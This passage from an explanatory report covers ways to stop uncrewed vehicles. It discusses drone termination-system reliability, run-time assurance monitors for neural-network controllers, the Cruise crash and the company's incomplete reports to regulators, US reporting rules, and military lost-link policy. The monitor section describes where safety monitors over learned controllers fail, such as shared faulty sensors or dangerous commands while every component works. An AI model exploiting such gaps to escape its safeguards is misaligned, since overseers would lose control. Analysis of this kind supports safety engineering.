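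EASA starts from the same point but reaches a lower rate than 1 in 10,000, at one escape beyond the buffer in 100,000 hours. It assumes that at most one loss of control in ten takes the drone out of its operational volume, because most end in a crash inside it. That is reasonable for a drone whose motors stop when something breaks, but it would have been wrong for the Airspeeder, which kept flying when it lost its signal.

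EASA also defines the 1 in 100 as the chance of the termination system failing in a flight hour, but then uses it as the chance that the system fails when the crew needs it. The two are the same only if somebody finds each fault quickly. If faults appear once in 100 hours and the crew checks the system only in the morning, there is about an 8 per cent chance that it has failed after eight hours of flying. The average over the day is about 4 per cent. The warning that tells a pilot the system has failed keeps the real figure close to EASA's.

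### How much the tests prove

EASA asks for at least 10 successful activations on a workbench, 10 with the system installed and 20 in flight, although drones under 900 grams can skip the flight tests. If one activation fails, the manufacturer must find the cause and start again with the workbench tests. In flight, the system may record the stop signal instead of cutting the motors.

Forty successes are weak evidence for a failure rate of 1 in 100, because a system that failed 1 time in 20 would still have about a 13 per cent chance of passing. EASA also requires as many further activations as the system will need in its lifetime, including routine checks. A drone checked on 300 days would need 300 more successes in a row, enough to support the 1 in 100 figure with 95 per cent confidence. But those activations mainly test for wear and provide little evidence about interference at an unfamiliar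 site, so the case for the system's reliability still depends heavily on the design rules.

After approval, operators must record failed activations, including the distance and any powerful transmitters nearby. Operators should tell the authority if failures occur more than once per 100 flight hours. These records could eventually provide better evidence than the tests, because they come from many places and many hours of use.

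### The unfinished European standard

The European standard EN 4709-006 is meant to set requirements for ending the flight of drones in product classes C5 and C6. It went to a formal vote on 2 April 2026 and was still unpublished in May, with publication planned for 30 August. The details below come from the draft, ASD-STAN's *Aerospace series* (2023), and the final text may differ.

The draft follows much of EASA's approach, with 10 activations on the ground and 20 in flight. It also addresses a problem EASA had noticed in earlier operations, that pilots may hesitate to end a flight because they fear losing the drone. A parachute or similar device that prevents major damage makes the decision easier. The Airspeeder's crew also had a reason to hesitate, because Alauda's own procedure put recovering the link before using the kill switch.

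The draft conflicts on one point with the lesson the AAIB drew from Goodwood. Under the draft, losing the termination function must not automatically end the flight, but with the AAIB's preferred relay wiring, losing the kill switch would end it. The draft's rule prevents a failed kill switch from bringing down a drone that is otherwise working, but it leaves the drone flying without a working one. The draft's definition of reliability also excludes false stops.

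The safer approach depends on the ground below and on what the pilot knows. Over a cleared field beside a crowd, an automatic stop is better, because the worst likely result is a wrecked drone. Over a road, warning the pilot would be better, because the pilot can then land the drone under control. Alauda's design included neither an automatic stop nor a warning to the pilot.

The draft also says that the flight controls and the automatic stop should rely on different outside systems for their position, but it accepts the use of more than one group of navigation satellites as enough. A jammer that blocks all satellite signals could therefore defeat both. The drone may then estimate its position from its own motion for a limited time. If it has no satellite fix by then, the automatic stop must switch itself off, leaving the pilot to stop the drone.

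### A simple monitor for a complex controller

A termination system usually destroys or damages the drone, so engineers want a safeguard that acts earlier. One option is run-time assurance, which the standards body ASTM International describes in its standard F3269. It is especially useful when the main controller is a neural network or other complex software that nobody can test in every situation.

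The complex controller flies the drone while it stays within set limits. A much simpler program, the monitor, keeps checking measurements such as height, speed and distance from a boundary. If the drone is about to break a limit, a switch hands control to a simple backup controller, which might make it hover, climb or land. Engineers focus their checks on the monitor, the switch and the backup, which are small enough to examine thoroughly. The complex controller can make mistakes, as long as the backup can recover from them.

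EASA's containment rule uses a basic form of this idea. A separate termination system can satisfy the condition on software development, even if the main flight software does not meet an accepted standard. The monitor may be a person or a position check, and the backup action is to end the flight.

The hard part is deciding when the backup controller should take over. For example, a drone might be descending at 8 metres per second under a learned controller, with a backup that needs 0.3 seconds to take control and can then brake at 4 metres per second squared. The drone would travel 2.4 metres during the delay and 8 metres while braking, so the takeover must begin at least 10.4 metres above the ground. If the monitor waits until the drone is 6 metres up, the drone will hit the ground at about 6 metres per second. But a learned controller that can brake at 6 metres per second squared needs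 only 5.3 metres to stop. If it normally brakes that late, a monitor set for the weaker backup will interrupt every landing. The designer must then improve the backup or make the learned controller fly more cautiously.

Run-time assurance could probably have helped at Goodwood. The drone's height limit was 20 metres, and at its rate of climb it would have passed that within about two seconds. A monitor with a height sensor could have detected this without a radio link. The flight controller was still keeping the drone level, so a backup program might have been able to bring it down under control, although without satellite navigation it could not have steered the drone to a particular spot.

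The method protects only against dangers the monitor can measure. A limit on height and position does not stop a drone from hitting someone inside its permitted area. If the monitor and the main controller use the same faulty height sensor, both can be wrong, and the shared-failure calculation applies again.

Ordinary fault tests can miss these problems. The tests in *Aerospace series* include disconnecting a component or causing a short circuit, but a learned controller can give a dangerous command while every component works. To test the monitor, engineers would have to make the controller give dangerous commands on purpose, close to each limit and in different winds, and count both late and unnecessary takeovers. Even after 20 successes in a row, the true failure rate could be almost 14 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence.

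## Vehicle records and incident reports, from 2021

At Goodwood, investigators had no flight recorder. Driverless taxis, by contrast, film and log almost everything around them, but the company that runs them holds the recordings, and officials may learn only what the company tells them. By the morning of 3 October 2023, more than 100 employees of the driverless-taxi company Cruise had learned that one of its cars had dragged an injured woman along a San Francisco street. Cruise briefed state and federal officials that day and did not mention the dragging.

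### What a useful record holds

Seven kinds of entry do most of the work in a mission record:

| Entry | What it can establish |
|---|---|
| Position and speed, with the time | When a drone crossed its boundary, or how far a car moved after a collision |
| System mode | Whether software or a person was in control, which in Tempe changed 0.02 seconds before impact |
| Sensor data | Whether the hazard was visible, and how the software classified it |
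| Software version | Whether the vehicle had the faulty code or a corrected version |
| Commands from people | What a pilot or remote helper ordered, such as the mistaken "No" in Austin |
| Messages sent and received | Whether a command reached the vehicle, and how long it took |
| Stop activations | Whether the stop acted when somebody used it |

The record needs to include both the raw sensor data and the software's interpretation of it, because investigators have to compare the two to find what the software missed. A side camera on the Cruise car showed the woman's feet and lower legs throughout, but the software was not tracking them.

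All the entries also need a common clock. If the clock on a remote helper's computer is two seconds ahead of the car's, and the car moves off one second after the helper answers, the logs will show the car moving first. The entries must also be frequent enough to capture brief events. The Cruise car stopped for less than a tenth of a second before it moved again, and a log that recorded its speed once a second could easily miss the stop.

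### Crash recorders and automated-driving recorders

Most new cars have an event data recorder, which saves measurements such as speed and braking when it detects a crash. The recording typically runs from a few seconds before the impact to a fraction of a second after it. Hitting a pedestrian may slow a car too little to trigger the recorder.

A data storage system for automated driving (DSSAD) instead keeps a running log of who or what was driving, whether or not there is a crash. The UN working party on automated vehicles agreed that the system's main purpose is to monitor safety and identify when the automated system was in control, according to a session report on GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks vehicle rules. Courts and insurers may also use the data to decide who was liable.

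UN Regulation 157 came into force on 22 January 2021, according to the United Nations (2020). It covers automated lane-keeping systems, which drive a car in its lane while a driver stays ready to take over. Each car needs a DSSAD that makes a dated and timed entry when the system:

- switches on or off, with the reason for switching off
- asks the driver to take over
- starts or ends an emergency manoeuvre
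- starts a manoeuvre to reach a minimal risk condition
- detects a collision or a severe failure

Investigators must also be able to tell which software version was running at the time. A later set of amendments covered lane changes and added entries for them.

A driverless taxi has no driver to hand over to, so a log built around handovers would be almost empty. The standards body IEEE (2023) defined DSSAD data for Levels 3 to 5, which include driverless cars. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Data Storage Systems for Automated Driving (DSSAD)* (2025), the UN's vehicle regulation forum endorsed a DSSAD guidance document in June 2025, while the forum's working groups looked for ways to write DSSAD requirements into a broader regulation on automated driving systems. *Regulatory preparation for ADS approval* (Chen and Hynd, 2025) describes the British government's part in choosing the data, which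 is meant to support safety monitoring and incident investigation.

The Cruise crash shows how much such a regulation would need to add. A typical crash recorder would have stopped recording before the car started moving again. A DSSAD that met only Regulation 157 would have recorded that software was in control and had begun to pull the car over, but not that a person was under it.

### The first American reporting order

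A company's crash records help the public only if the company has to report what is in them. In June 2021 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator, issued Standing General Order 2021-01, which required companies to report a serious crash within one day and update the report after ten days. A 2023 amendment added a five-day deadline for some less serious crashes (Walters and Watkins, 2023, *NHTSA Amends Standing General Order on Reporting ADS- and ADAS-Involved Crashes*).

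The order applied if the automated system was on at any time in the 30 seconds before the crash. In October 2021, a Pony.ai test car hit a road divider and a traffic sign within 2.5 seconds of its driving system shutting down, according to the California Assembly Transportation Committee's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026). The software had flagged a harmless rounding difference as an error in the car's position. If the order had covered only systems that were on at the moment of impact, Pony.ai would not have had to report this crash under it.

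Each report also needed a written account of the "pre-crash, crash, and post-crash details". Cruise's reports failed on the last of these.

### The crash on 2 October 2023

The fullest account is in a filing that Cruise (2024) made to the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which regulates ride-hailing and driverless passenger services. It contains two documents by firms that Cruise hired, a report by the law firm Quinn Emanuel on Cruise's dealings with officials and an analysis of the crash by the engineering consultancy Exponent.

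At about 9:29 p.m. an empty Cruise car and a Nissan with a human driver set off in neighbouring lanes from a traffic light in San Francisco. Ahead of them, a woman crossing against the pedestrian signal had paused in the Nissan's lane. The times below are measured from the moment the Cruise car hit her.

| Seconds | Event |
|---|---|
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits the woman at about 22 mph (35 km/h) without braking; the Cruise car is travelling at about 18 mph (28 km/h) |
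| −0.8 | She lands in the Cruise car's lane |
| −0.3 | The software classifies her correctly for the last time |
| −0.25 | The software starts to brake and steer because something is in the lane |
| 0 | The Cruise car hits her at 18.6 mph (30 km/h) |
| 0.2 | Its left front wheel runs over her |
| 1.8 | The car stops for less than a tenth of a second, then moves off with her underneath |
| 5.8 | The software detects that one rear wheel is out of step with the others and orders an immediate stop |
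| 8.8 | The car comes to rest, having dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres) at up to 7.7 mph (12 km/h) |

The Nissan's driver fled. Exponent concluded that the Cruise car may have been unable to avoid the first impact and that a reasonable human driver probably could not have avoided it either. But an attentive driver would have known the car had hit something and would not have driven on without checking.

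The Cruise car drove on because its software misidentified where the car had hit the pedestrian. Just before the impact, the laser sensors used by the collision software could detect only her raised leg, off to one side, so the software recorded a side collision, which it treated as less serious than a frontal one. A frontal collision would have triggered an emergency stop, but a side collision required the car to pull over to the outermost lane. The car was already in that lane, but its map had the edge of the lane wrong, so the software kept searching for a place to stop.

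Pulling over is normally a way to reach a minimal risk condition, but here it added to the woman's injuries. The car never detected that it was dragging somebody and stopped only because of the mismatched wheel. At a meeting the next day, Cruise's chief executive, Kyle Vogt, reportedly said it was good that the car had stopped after 20 feet, because it could have kept driving for up to 100 feet or a whole block while looking for a place to pull over.

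### What Cruise told officials

At 3:45 a.m. on 3 October, Matthew Wood, Cruise's director of systems integrity, told colleagues in an online chat that the car had moved with the woman underneath. More than 100 people attended a 6:00 a.m. meeting where this was discussed. The company was preoccupied with early news stories that blamed its car for the whole accident and left out the Nissan. Its press staff kept telling reporters that the car "came to a complete stop immediately after impacting" the woman, even after senior managers had discussed the dragging.

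Cruise had a 45-second video of the whole incident. Its staff planned to show it to officials, let it "speak for itself" and answer any questions.

| Officials, 3 October | The video | The dragging |
|---|---|---|
| Mayor's office, 9:05 a.m. | Played twice over a poor connection | Not discussed |
| NHTSA, 10:30 a.m. | Froze or went blank; in one showing Wood paused it after the impact and did not restart it | Not discussed |
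| California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), 11:30 a.m. | Disputed | Not discussed |
| CPUC, by phone, about 12:30 p.m. | Cruise says it offered to show the video; the CPUC's analyst recalls no offer | Not discussed |
| City transport, police and fire officials, 3:30 p.m. | Played without trouble | Officials asked about it at once, and Cruise confirmed it |

The DMV says the video it saw ended when the car first stopped. Most of the Cruise staff at the meeting said they had played the whole video, but one agreed with the DMV, and a search of Wood's computer was inconclusive. Quinn Emanuel thinks Cruise probably played or tried to play the full version, but that connection problems may have kept the DMV from seeing the end. The city meeting supports this, because officials who could see the video clearly there immediately asked about the car's second movement. Which version played matters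 less because the Cruise staff at the DMV meeting could have told the officials about the dragging.

Before the NHTSA meeting, one of Cruise's lawyers had called the car's second movement, which dragged the pedestrian, the "biggest issue candidly", according to a colleague's notes. Cruise sent NHTSA the full video at 1:40 p.m., but left the dragging out of the written report it filed an hour later. A paralegal who did not know about the dragging had drafted the report, and two lawyers were given the draft to review. In its ten-day report, Cruise wrote that there were "no updates". It first described the second movement in a crash report to NHTSA on 3 November, after its part-owner General Motors (GM) had pressed for a fuller account. On 19 October, Cruise had told the CPUC in writing that the car had tried to pull over, without mentioning the dragging. It had then described the dragging in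 a public blog post on 24 October.

Two current or former employees told Quinn Emanuel that a colleague was relieved the DMV had not asked about the dragging. The firm still found that the evidence did not establish an intention to mislead, and blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators. That conclusion should be treated with caution because the firm interviewed no regulators. Smith (2024), in *On Cruise's Crash (and Quinn's Report)*, also noted that the firm's clients included both Cruise and GM and that it did not report GM's internal discussions.

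In November 2024 Cruise admitted giving NHTSA a false record "with the intent to impede, obstruct, or influence" the investigation, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*. A company may accept a charge to avoid a trial, but an admission of intent should carry more weight than its own law firm's finding.

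### The consequences for Cruise

On 24 October 2023 the DMV suspended Cruise's permits for driverless cars. It said the cars were a danger to pedestrians and that Cruise had hindered its safety assessment by failing to disclose the second movement. Cruise then stopped driverless service everywhere and recalled 950 cars to change how they behaved after a collision.

The CPUC fined Cruise $112,500, according to SFist's *Feds Issue Consent Order to Cruise With $1.5 Million Penalty* (2024). Cruise's September 2024 settlement with NHTSA required a $1.5 million payment, a plan for correcting its reporting, and two years of extra reports on traffic violations and software updates. In the criminal case, Cruise was fined $500,000 and entered an agreement that lets prosecutors revive the charge if it breaks the terms within three years.

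These penalties come to about $2.1 million, but losing the permit probably cost Cruise far more. Vogt resigned, and the company dismissed nine executives and laid off 24 per cent of its staff, according to Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024). Cruise never regained its driverless permit in California, and GM later stopped funding the company.

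### Reporting rules since 2025

NHTSA eased the federal order in an amendment that took effect on 16 June 2025. NHTSA's chief counsel, Peter Simshauser, said in FleetOwner's *NHTSA loosens autonomous vehicle regulations* (2025) that developers would "spend less time on unnecessary process". Some had speculated in early 2025 that the new administration would repeal the order, according to Sidley's *NHTSA Announces New Policies to Promote Autonomous Vehicles*.

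NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) requires companies that NHTSA names and serves with the order to report crashes. They include makers of automated vehicles and equipment, and operators of driverless fleets. The order also covers Level 2 systems, which steer and control speed while a human driver supervises. A car counts as involved in a crash if its steering or braking contributed to someone else's collision, even if nothing touched the car. The reporting deadline runs from when the company hears of the crash from any source, including the news, even if the report is unconfirmed.

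The table sets these deadlines beside California's 2026 rules and the FAA's Part 107 rules, which cover most commercial flights by small American drones.

| What happened | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Automated car or Level 2 car: a death, a trip to hospital, a collision with a pedestrian, cyclist or similar road user, or an inflated airbag | 5 days |
| Automated car: a crash after which any vehicle needs towing | 5 days |
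| Automated car: a lesser crash with more than $1,000 of damage, and some with less | 15th of the following month |
| California: police notice that a driverless car broke a traffic law | 72 hours |
| California: the same, marked for priority review | 24 hours |
| Small drone: a serious injury, a loss of consciousness, or more than $500 of damage to other property | 10 days |

Under the amendment, Cruise would have five days instead of one to report the San Francisco crash. The extra time is reasonable if it produces a complete account, since Cruise filed its first report within hours and got it wrong. But the amendment weakens the early warning to NHTSA, and haste alone doesn't explain Cruise's failure, because its ten-day report left out the same information.

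A company may ask NHTSA to keep three parts of a report confidential: the version of the automated system, whether the car was within its approved operating conditions, and the written narrative. It must justify the request and mark the exact words in the narrative that it wants withheld. Late, incomplete or untruthful reports can lead to penalties of up to $27,874 per violation per day, with a maximum of about $139 million for a related series of violations.

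The order lasts until April 2028. Mondaq's *NHTSA to Propose Rule Codifying Crash Reporting Requirements* gave an expiry date of April 2026, but that probably refers to the separate federal approval that NHTSA needs in order to collect information. In May 2026 NHTSA asked for that approval to be reinstated for three years, with changes. It had planned to propose a permanent rule in late 2025.

California adopted new rules on 28 April 2026 that require companies to report crashes to the DMV whether the car is on a testing or a deployment permit. The Cruise case had exposed a gap in the earlier rules, which required crash reports only for cars on a testing permit. Cruise had concluded that it owed the DMV no written account of the October crash because the car was on a deployment permit. Companies must now report in the federal format, even if the federal order ends.

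The state also replaced its reports of disengagements, a count that critics had called easy to manipulate. Companies must instead report total mileage, system failures and every time a driverless car gets stuck in a traffic lane and someone has to drive or retrieve it. The DMV had previously learned of these stoppages only from social media and the news. Police notices have short deadlines because they go to the company, which must pass them on. KTVU's *Autonomous vehicles will start getting traffic tickets on California streets* cites the DMV for a start date of 1 July 2026, while the California Assembly Transportation Committee gives 1 January.

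Drone operators in the United States have to report much less. The operator of a driverless car that touches a pedestrian without hurting them must report any resulting damage or alleged injury within five days, but Part 107 requires no report when a small drone hits someone and causes only a bruise. It also requires no report when a drone flies away and lands in an empty field, although the same fault could have brought it down on a crowd. Part 107 does not require a flight recorder either, so investigators may have little to examine even after a reported accident.

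### What should companies have to disclose?

Companies object, with some reason, that raw crash counts mislead. A fleet with 20 crashes in 10 million miles has four times as many crashes as a fleet with 5 in 1 million miles, but its crash rate is lower, at 2 per million miles compared with 5. According to the California Assembly Transportation Committee, companies had reported 1,352 crashes in California and 435 in Arizona, but those totals cannot show which state's cars were safer.

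Researchers need more published data. The federal crash report doesn't include the number of miles a fleet drove, so they have to find mileage elsewhere. California's new mileage reports should help if the state publishes them by city and type of road, since a mile on an empty suburban street is easier to drive than one downtown. The crash reports also contain errors. NHTSA says companies recorded some Level 2 systems as fully automated and some fully automated systems as Level 2, and it is working with them to correct the data.

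Crash counts also combine very different events. A study cited by the committee found that 58 per cent of the automated-vehicle crashes reported to the DMV from 2018 to 2022 were rear-end collisions. A company can fairly say that another driver usually causes such a crash by following too closely, but the automated car's braking can also be at issue. NHTSA investigated Cruise over cars that braked too hard and were hit from behind, and closed the case in 2024 after a software recall. A useful report therefore has to explain why the car braked.

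Trade secrets are a stronger reason for withholding details. The public copy of Exponent's analysis leaves out some of the sensors that detect a collision and parts of the rules for choosing a response. Competitors could learn from those details, but without them an outside engineer cannot tell which other collisions might have made a Cruise car pull over. A regulator can read the full version in confidence, as NHTSA does with reports that are redacted for the public. The public still needs to know what the car did, what harm followed and what the company changed, all of which the company can disclose without releasing source code.

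Privacy can also be a real concern. One worker at the San Francisco scene believed that Cruise kept his photographs off its usual chat channel to protect the injured woman. Employees said Vogt wanted to show reporters only four seconds of video to keep them from seeing her injuries. But Cruise could have withheld the pictures and still reported in writing that the car had dragged her. NHTSA points out that police and public crash databases already release most of the facts its form requires.

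Near misses are the largest gap in incident reporting. The driverless taxi that passed the school bus in Austin hit nothing, so the federal order did not require a report. When NHTSA opened its investigation of Cruise cars and pedestrians in October 2023, two of its four cases came from public posts rather than company reports. Consumer Reports' *CR Comments to NHTSA on Crash Reporting for Automated Driving Systems* calls mandatory incident reporting essential to the agency's work, but an order limited to crashes leaves out many incidents that could warn of danger. Companies also generally do not disclose how often their cars request remote assistance.

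California now requires companies to report one kind of near miss, in which a car brakes at more than 5 metres per second squared for at least half a second and slows by at least 3 metres per second. The rule covers only cars operating under a testing permit, on roads with a limit of 35 mph or more. It leaves out Waymo's passenger service, which operates under a deployment permit, and the 25 mph street where the Cruise crash happened. Counting hard stops could also tempt a company to make its cars brake less, as Uber did before the Tempe crash. The DMV should read the figures together with crashes and mileage, and not treat fewer hard stops as proof of safer driving.

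### How to review an event

A review depends on evidence secured early. In San Francisco, police let Cruise take the car away instead of impounding it, in exchange for a 14-second video that ended before the dragging. A 45-second video was ready at 2:14 a.m., but Cruise's system did not alert anyone until it had processed all the car's other data, more than four hours later. Before 10 October, Cruise had not interviewed the remote helpers who had been connected to the car, one of whom had seen and heard the bumps.

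An operator should copy the vehicle's data, including the software version and map, before anyone restarts or repairs it. It should compute a digital fingerprint of each file, so that others can later check that nobody has altered it, and give investigators a full copy of the data. Within a day or so, it should interview everyone who was at the scene or connected to the vehicle. Sending officials the video file, with a written summary of everything known so far, avoids later arguments about what they saw on a video call.

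The analysis should come from people whose pay and reputation do not depend on the result. Exponent's work was detailed and in places damaging to its client, but Exponent relied on data from Cruise and said it could not guarantee that the data were complete. An accident investigation agency that can legally demand records is in a better position. If no agency takes the case, the operator can at least let outside analysts collect the data themselves and publish their findings without its approval. Quinn Emanuel recommended that a senior engineer and a regulatory lawyer approve every report to regulators, and that Cruise amend reports as it learned more.

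Every contributing cause then needs a correction, with a named person responsible, a deadline and a list of the affected vehicles. For Cruise, correcting only the response to side collisions would have left the faulty map and the inability to recognise a person under the car uncorrected. The company also had to decide whether its cars could keep driving in the meantime. On 3 October, its engineers asked whether to ground the fleet. Vogt and the chief operating officer decided against it, and Vogt reportedly called the crash an "edge case". Driverless cars with the same fault stayed on the road for another three weeks.

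Waiting to see whether a rare accident recurs is a poor way to check a correction. The October crash was Cruise's first pedestrian injury in more than 5 million miles. If a fault causes an accident once in 5 million miles on average and the correction does nothing, a fleet still has about a 5 per cent chance of driving 15 million miles without another one.

Engineers can learn more by replaying the recorded crash. They should first confirm that the old software makes the same mistake in the replay, then run the new software on it. Next they should vary where the person lands, how much of the body the sensors can see and whether the map is right, and repeat the most important cases on a closed course with a dummy. They also need to count how often the software makes the opposite mistake and keeps a car stopped in a live traffic lane after a trivial bump. Road mileage is a useful final check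 only after these tests. Cruise never ran that check on its corrected software in driverless passenger service, because it never restarted the service.

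## Stopping military drones and uncrewed boats, from 2023

Civil operators plan for radio links that fail by accident, but in war an enemy can jam them by drowning out the signal with radio noise. Jamming easily defeats a weapon that stops whenever it loses its link, as a vehicle with a heartbeat circuit does. A weapon that keeps going without its link is harder to defeat, but nobody can call it back if civilians enter the area or the target turns out to be wrong.

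In January 2023, the US Defense Department revised Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomous weapons. The revision was the first major update since 2012, according to Scharre (2023), who led the drafting of the original.

### What Directive 3000.09 requires

Under the revised directive, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), an autonomous weapon is one that can select and attack targets after activation without further action by an operator. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only targets that an operator has selected, although its software may find and rank them or time the shot. The directive covers both kinds but leaves out unarmed vehicles. Its main requirements are:

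- **Human judgment.** The design must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".
- **Time and area.** The weapon must complete an attack within a period and an area that match what the commander and operator intended.
- **Ending an engagement.** If it cannot keep to those limits, it must end the attack or get further input from the operator before continuing.
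- **Controls.** Trained operators must be able to see the system's status and have clear procedures for switching its functions on and off.
- **Testing.** Testers must try the weapon in realistic conditions against an opponent who adapts and takes countermeasures, and must look for behaviour that nobody anticipated. After a software change, they must check that critical safety features still work.

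The directive does not define "appropriate", require a person to approve each attack, or set a maximum time or area. A commander who decides before launch on an area, a type of target and a time may have exercised enough judgment to comply.

These rules matter most when the weapon has no link to its operator. A weapon about to exceed its limits must then end the attack because it cannot receive operator input. However, the directive does not prohibit an autonomous weapon from attacking without a link while it remains within its limits. It lists jamming and degraded communications among the causes of failure and requires designers to reduce the likelihood and consequences of failures, but it lets them decide how the weapon should respond.

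The earlier version, the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2012), dealt with lost links more directly. If communications failed, a semi-autonomous weapon on an uncrewed vehicle was not allowed to select and attack targets that an authorised person had not already chosen. The 2023 text no longer states this rule. Its definition of a semi-autonomous weapon still leaves the choice of targets to the operator, so the omission may have little practical effect, but designers now have to infer the rule from that definition.

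Three senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding. Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt, as are some supervised systems that defend bases, ships or vehicles by attacking objects such as incoming missiles. The deputy secretary can waive this review for urgent military needs, but the waiver clause does not cover the testing rules.

A weakness of the exemption for semi-autonomous weapons is that it can cover weapons able to operate fully autonomously. Some of these count as semi-autonomous "by doctrine and policy alone", according to Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*. An order or a software setting may be all that keeps such a weapon from choosing its own targets after the link fails.

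### The text in force

On 5 June 2026, President Trump ordered the department in *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) to update the directive within 90 days, by 3 September, and to review it every year. The department does not appear to have published an update by early December, so the January 2023 text remains the latest public version.

There is some dispute about how much force the policy still has. Human Rights Watch's *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) argues that a Pentagon memo of January 2026 "apparently removed" the requirement for human judgment. The June order weakens that reading, since the president would be unlikely to tell the department to update a policy that no longer applied. A week after the order, Gallego (2026), a US senator, asked the defense secretary how the department would reduce the risks if its revision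 shortened testing or limited commanders' ability to exercise judgment.

The June memorandum also limits who may hold a kill switch. Agencies must ensure that no company can disable or degrade an AI system the military depends on without the government's knowledge and approval. The order followed a dispute in which the AI company Anthropic refused to remove contract safeguards against the use of its models in fully autonomous weapons, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. The government's position is understandable, because a supplier that could switch off a weapon during a battle would have command authority that nobody had given it. But the requirement also removes a possible outside check on how the military uses the weapon.

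### Return, loiter, self-destruct or continue

Designers have four basic responses to a lost link:

| Response | Advantage | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Return to a set place | Saves the vehicle and takes it away from the target | Jamming ends the mission, and the vehicle must still be able to navigate |
| Loiter or idle | Gives the link time to recover | Uses up fuel, and a stationary vehicle can be in the way |
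| Self-destruct | Prevents a runaway and makes capture less useful | A brief loss of signal destroys the vehicle, and debris may hit people |
| Continue within fixed limits | Jamming the link alone does not defeat it | Nobody can correct a mistake or respond to a change |

A designer can combine them, as in the lost-link procedures of earlier military drones. The decision to keep moving is also separate from the decision to keep attacking, so a drone without a link can continue along its route while its software blocks any attack on a target that a person has not chosen. The 2012 rule was based on this principle, which still lets a jammed drone finish a reconnaissance flight.

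Adding more radios helps less in war than in civil use, because an enemy may jam several channels at once. The enemy may also jam or imitate satellite signals, so the weapon may not have a reliable position for staying inside its permitted area. A time limit is harder to defeat because it needs only an onboard clock. A simple onboard monitor of the kind used in run-time assurance can enforce both the area and time limits without a radio link.

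Neither limit is enough alone. A drone flying at 30 metres per second covers 18 km in ten minutes, so with only a ten-minute limit it could end up anywhere in an area of about 1,000 square kilometres. A boundary 1 km in radius reduces that to about 3 square kilometres. But the operator's knowledge of who is inside the boundary soon goes out of date:

| Time since the operator last checked | Distance a person can walk | Distance a car can drive at 15 m/s |
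|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 84 m | 900 m |
| 10 minutes | 840 m | 9 km |

A circle that was empty at launch may therefore have people in it ten minutes later. The missing recall command matters less with a shorter time limit, because people have less time to enter the circle.

Autonomous weapons have already killed people inside areas that an operator selected. *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* (Castellanos-Jankiewicz, 2026) describes a swarm of ten drones that struck a field near Bakhmut, Ukraine, in about 2024 and killed at least two soldiers. A Ukrainian drone maker said AI had identified the targets: "We just launch it and we know everything will be dead". If that is accurate, the last human decision was the choice of area, which could protect civilians only if none were there.

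### The Navy's drone boats off California

The US Navy's test accidents in 2025 involved no enemy. The fullest public accounts come from journalists, who relied partly on unnamed sources and leaked material.

The Wall Street Journal (2025) reported that more than a dozen uncrewed boats failed in May during a test using control software from the defence company Anduril. The boats rejected commands and automatically idled, as they were designed to do as a fail-safe. They became obstacles to other vessels, and crews had to tow them to shore. Sailors warned in a report of "extreme risk to force and potential for loss of life" if nobody corrected the problems. Anduril described such failures as a normal part of developing and testing weapons.

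Reuters (2025) reported two further accidents. In one, a support boat was towing an uncrewed boat made by BlackSea Technologies when the towed boat suddenly accelerated. The support boat capsized and threw its captain into the water. Rescuers recovered the captain, who declined medical treatment.

The other accident, in July, involved uncrewed boats made by BlackSea and its rival Saronic. One boat stalled. While officials were trying to correct a software fault, a second boat hit the stalled boat's side, jumped over its deck and landed back in the water. Reuters obtained video of the collision.

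A source told Reuters that both accidents resulted from software failures and human error, including poor communication between the boats' own systems and the separate software steering them. Reuters did not publish the commands sent to the boats, so it is unclear whether a person or the software ordered the towed boat to accelerate. After the July collision, the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit indefinitely paused a contract worth nearly $20 million with L3Harris, which supplied some of the control software. The Navy does not appear to have published a full investigation report on either accident.

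The July collision shows that an idle boat can still be a hazard. In a current of half a metre per second, a stopped boat drifts at 1.8 km an hour, and other boats must avoid it. When one boat fails in a group test, nearby boats should slow down or keep clear, even if their own software is working. The towing accident called for a simpler precaution, a physical switch that disconnects the engine from the control software. The crew should be able to use it and see that it has worked before attaching a line.

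Directive 3000.09 excludes unarmed vehicles, though an uncrewed boat can hurt people without carrying a weapon. The directive might therefore not have covered these tests even if it had been perfectly enforced.

### The Russian S-70

On 5 October 2024, a large Russian drone fell near Kostiantynivka, in Ukrainian-held territory in the Donetsk region. It was identified from its wreckage as an S-70 Okhotnik, a stealth combat drone that, according to BBC News (2024), weighs more than 20 tonnes. Videos from the ground showed two aircraft flying close together before one fired on the other.

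Most of the explanation is inference:

| Claim | Basis |
|---|---|
| The aircraft that crashed was an S-70 | Wreckage and video |
| A missile from another aircraft brought it down | Video |
| The other aircraft was Russian | Inferred from the two flying together and from what Ukrainian officials and analysts said |
| The drone had stopped responding to its controllers | Inferred from its flight into Ukrainian-held territory and from the shooting |
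| Jamming broke the link | A possible cause, without public evidence |
| The pilot fired to keep the drone out of Ukrainian hands | Inferred; Russia had given no public explanation when the BBC reported the case |

If the inferences are right, Russia faced much the same problem as the US Air Force did with its runaway Reaper in 2009, and likewise used a fighter to shoot down its own drone as a last resort. Either the drone had no self-destruct system, the system failed, or the controllers could not trigger it. A fighter is a poor substitute for a self-destruct system because it has to be nearby and its pilot cannot choose exactly where the wreck will land. Shooting down the drone prevented the capture of a working aircraft, but the wreck landed where Ukrainian specialists could study its parts.

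### Who should set the limits?

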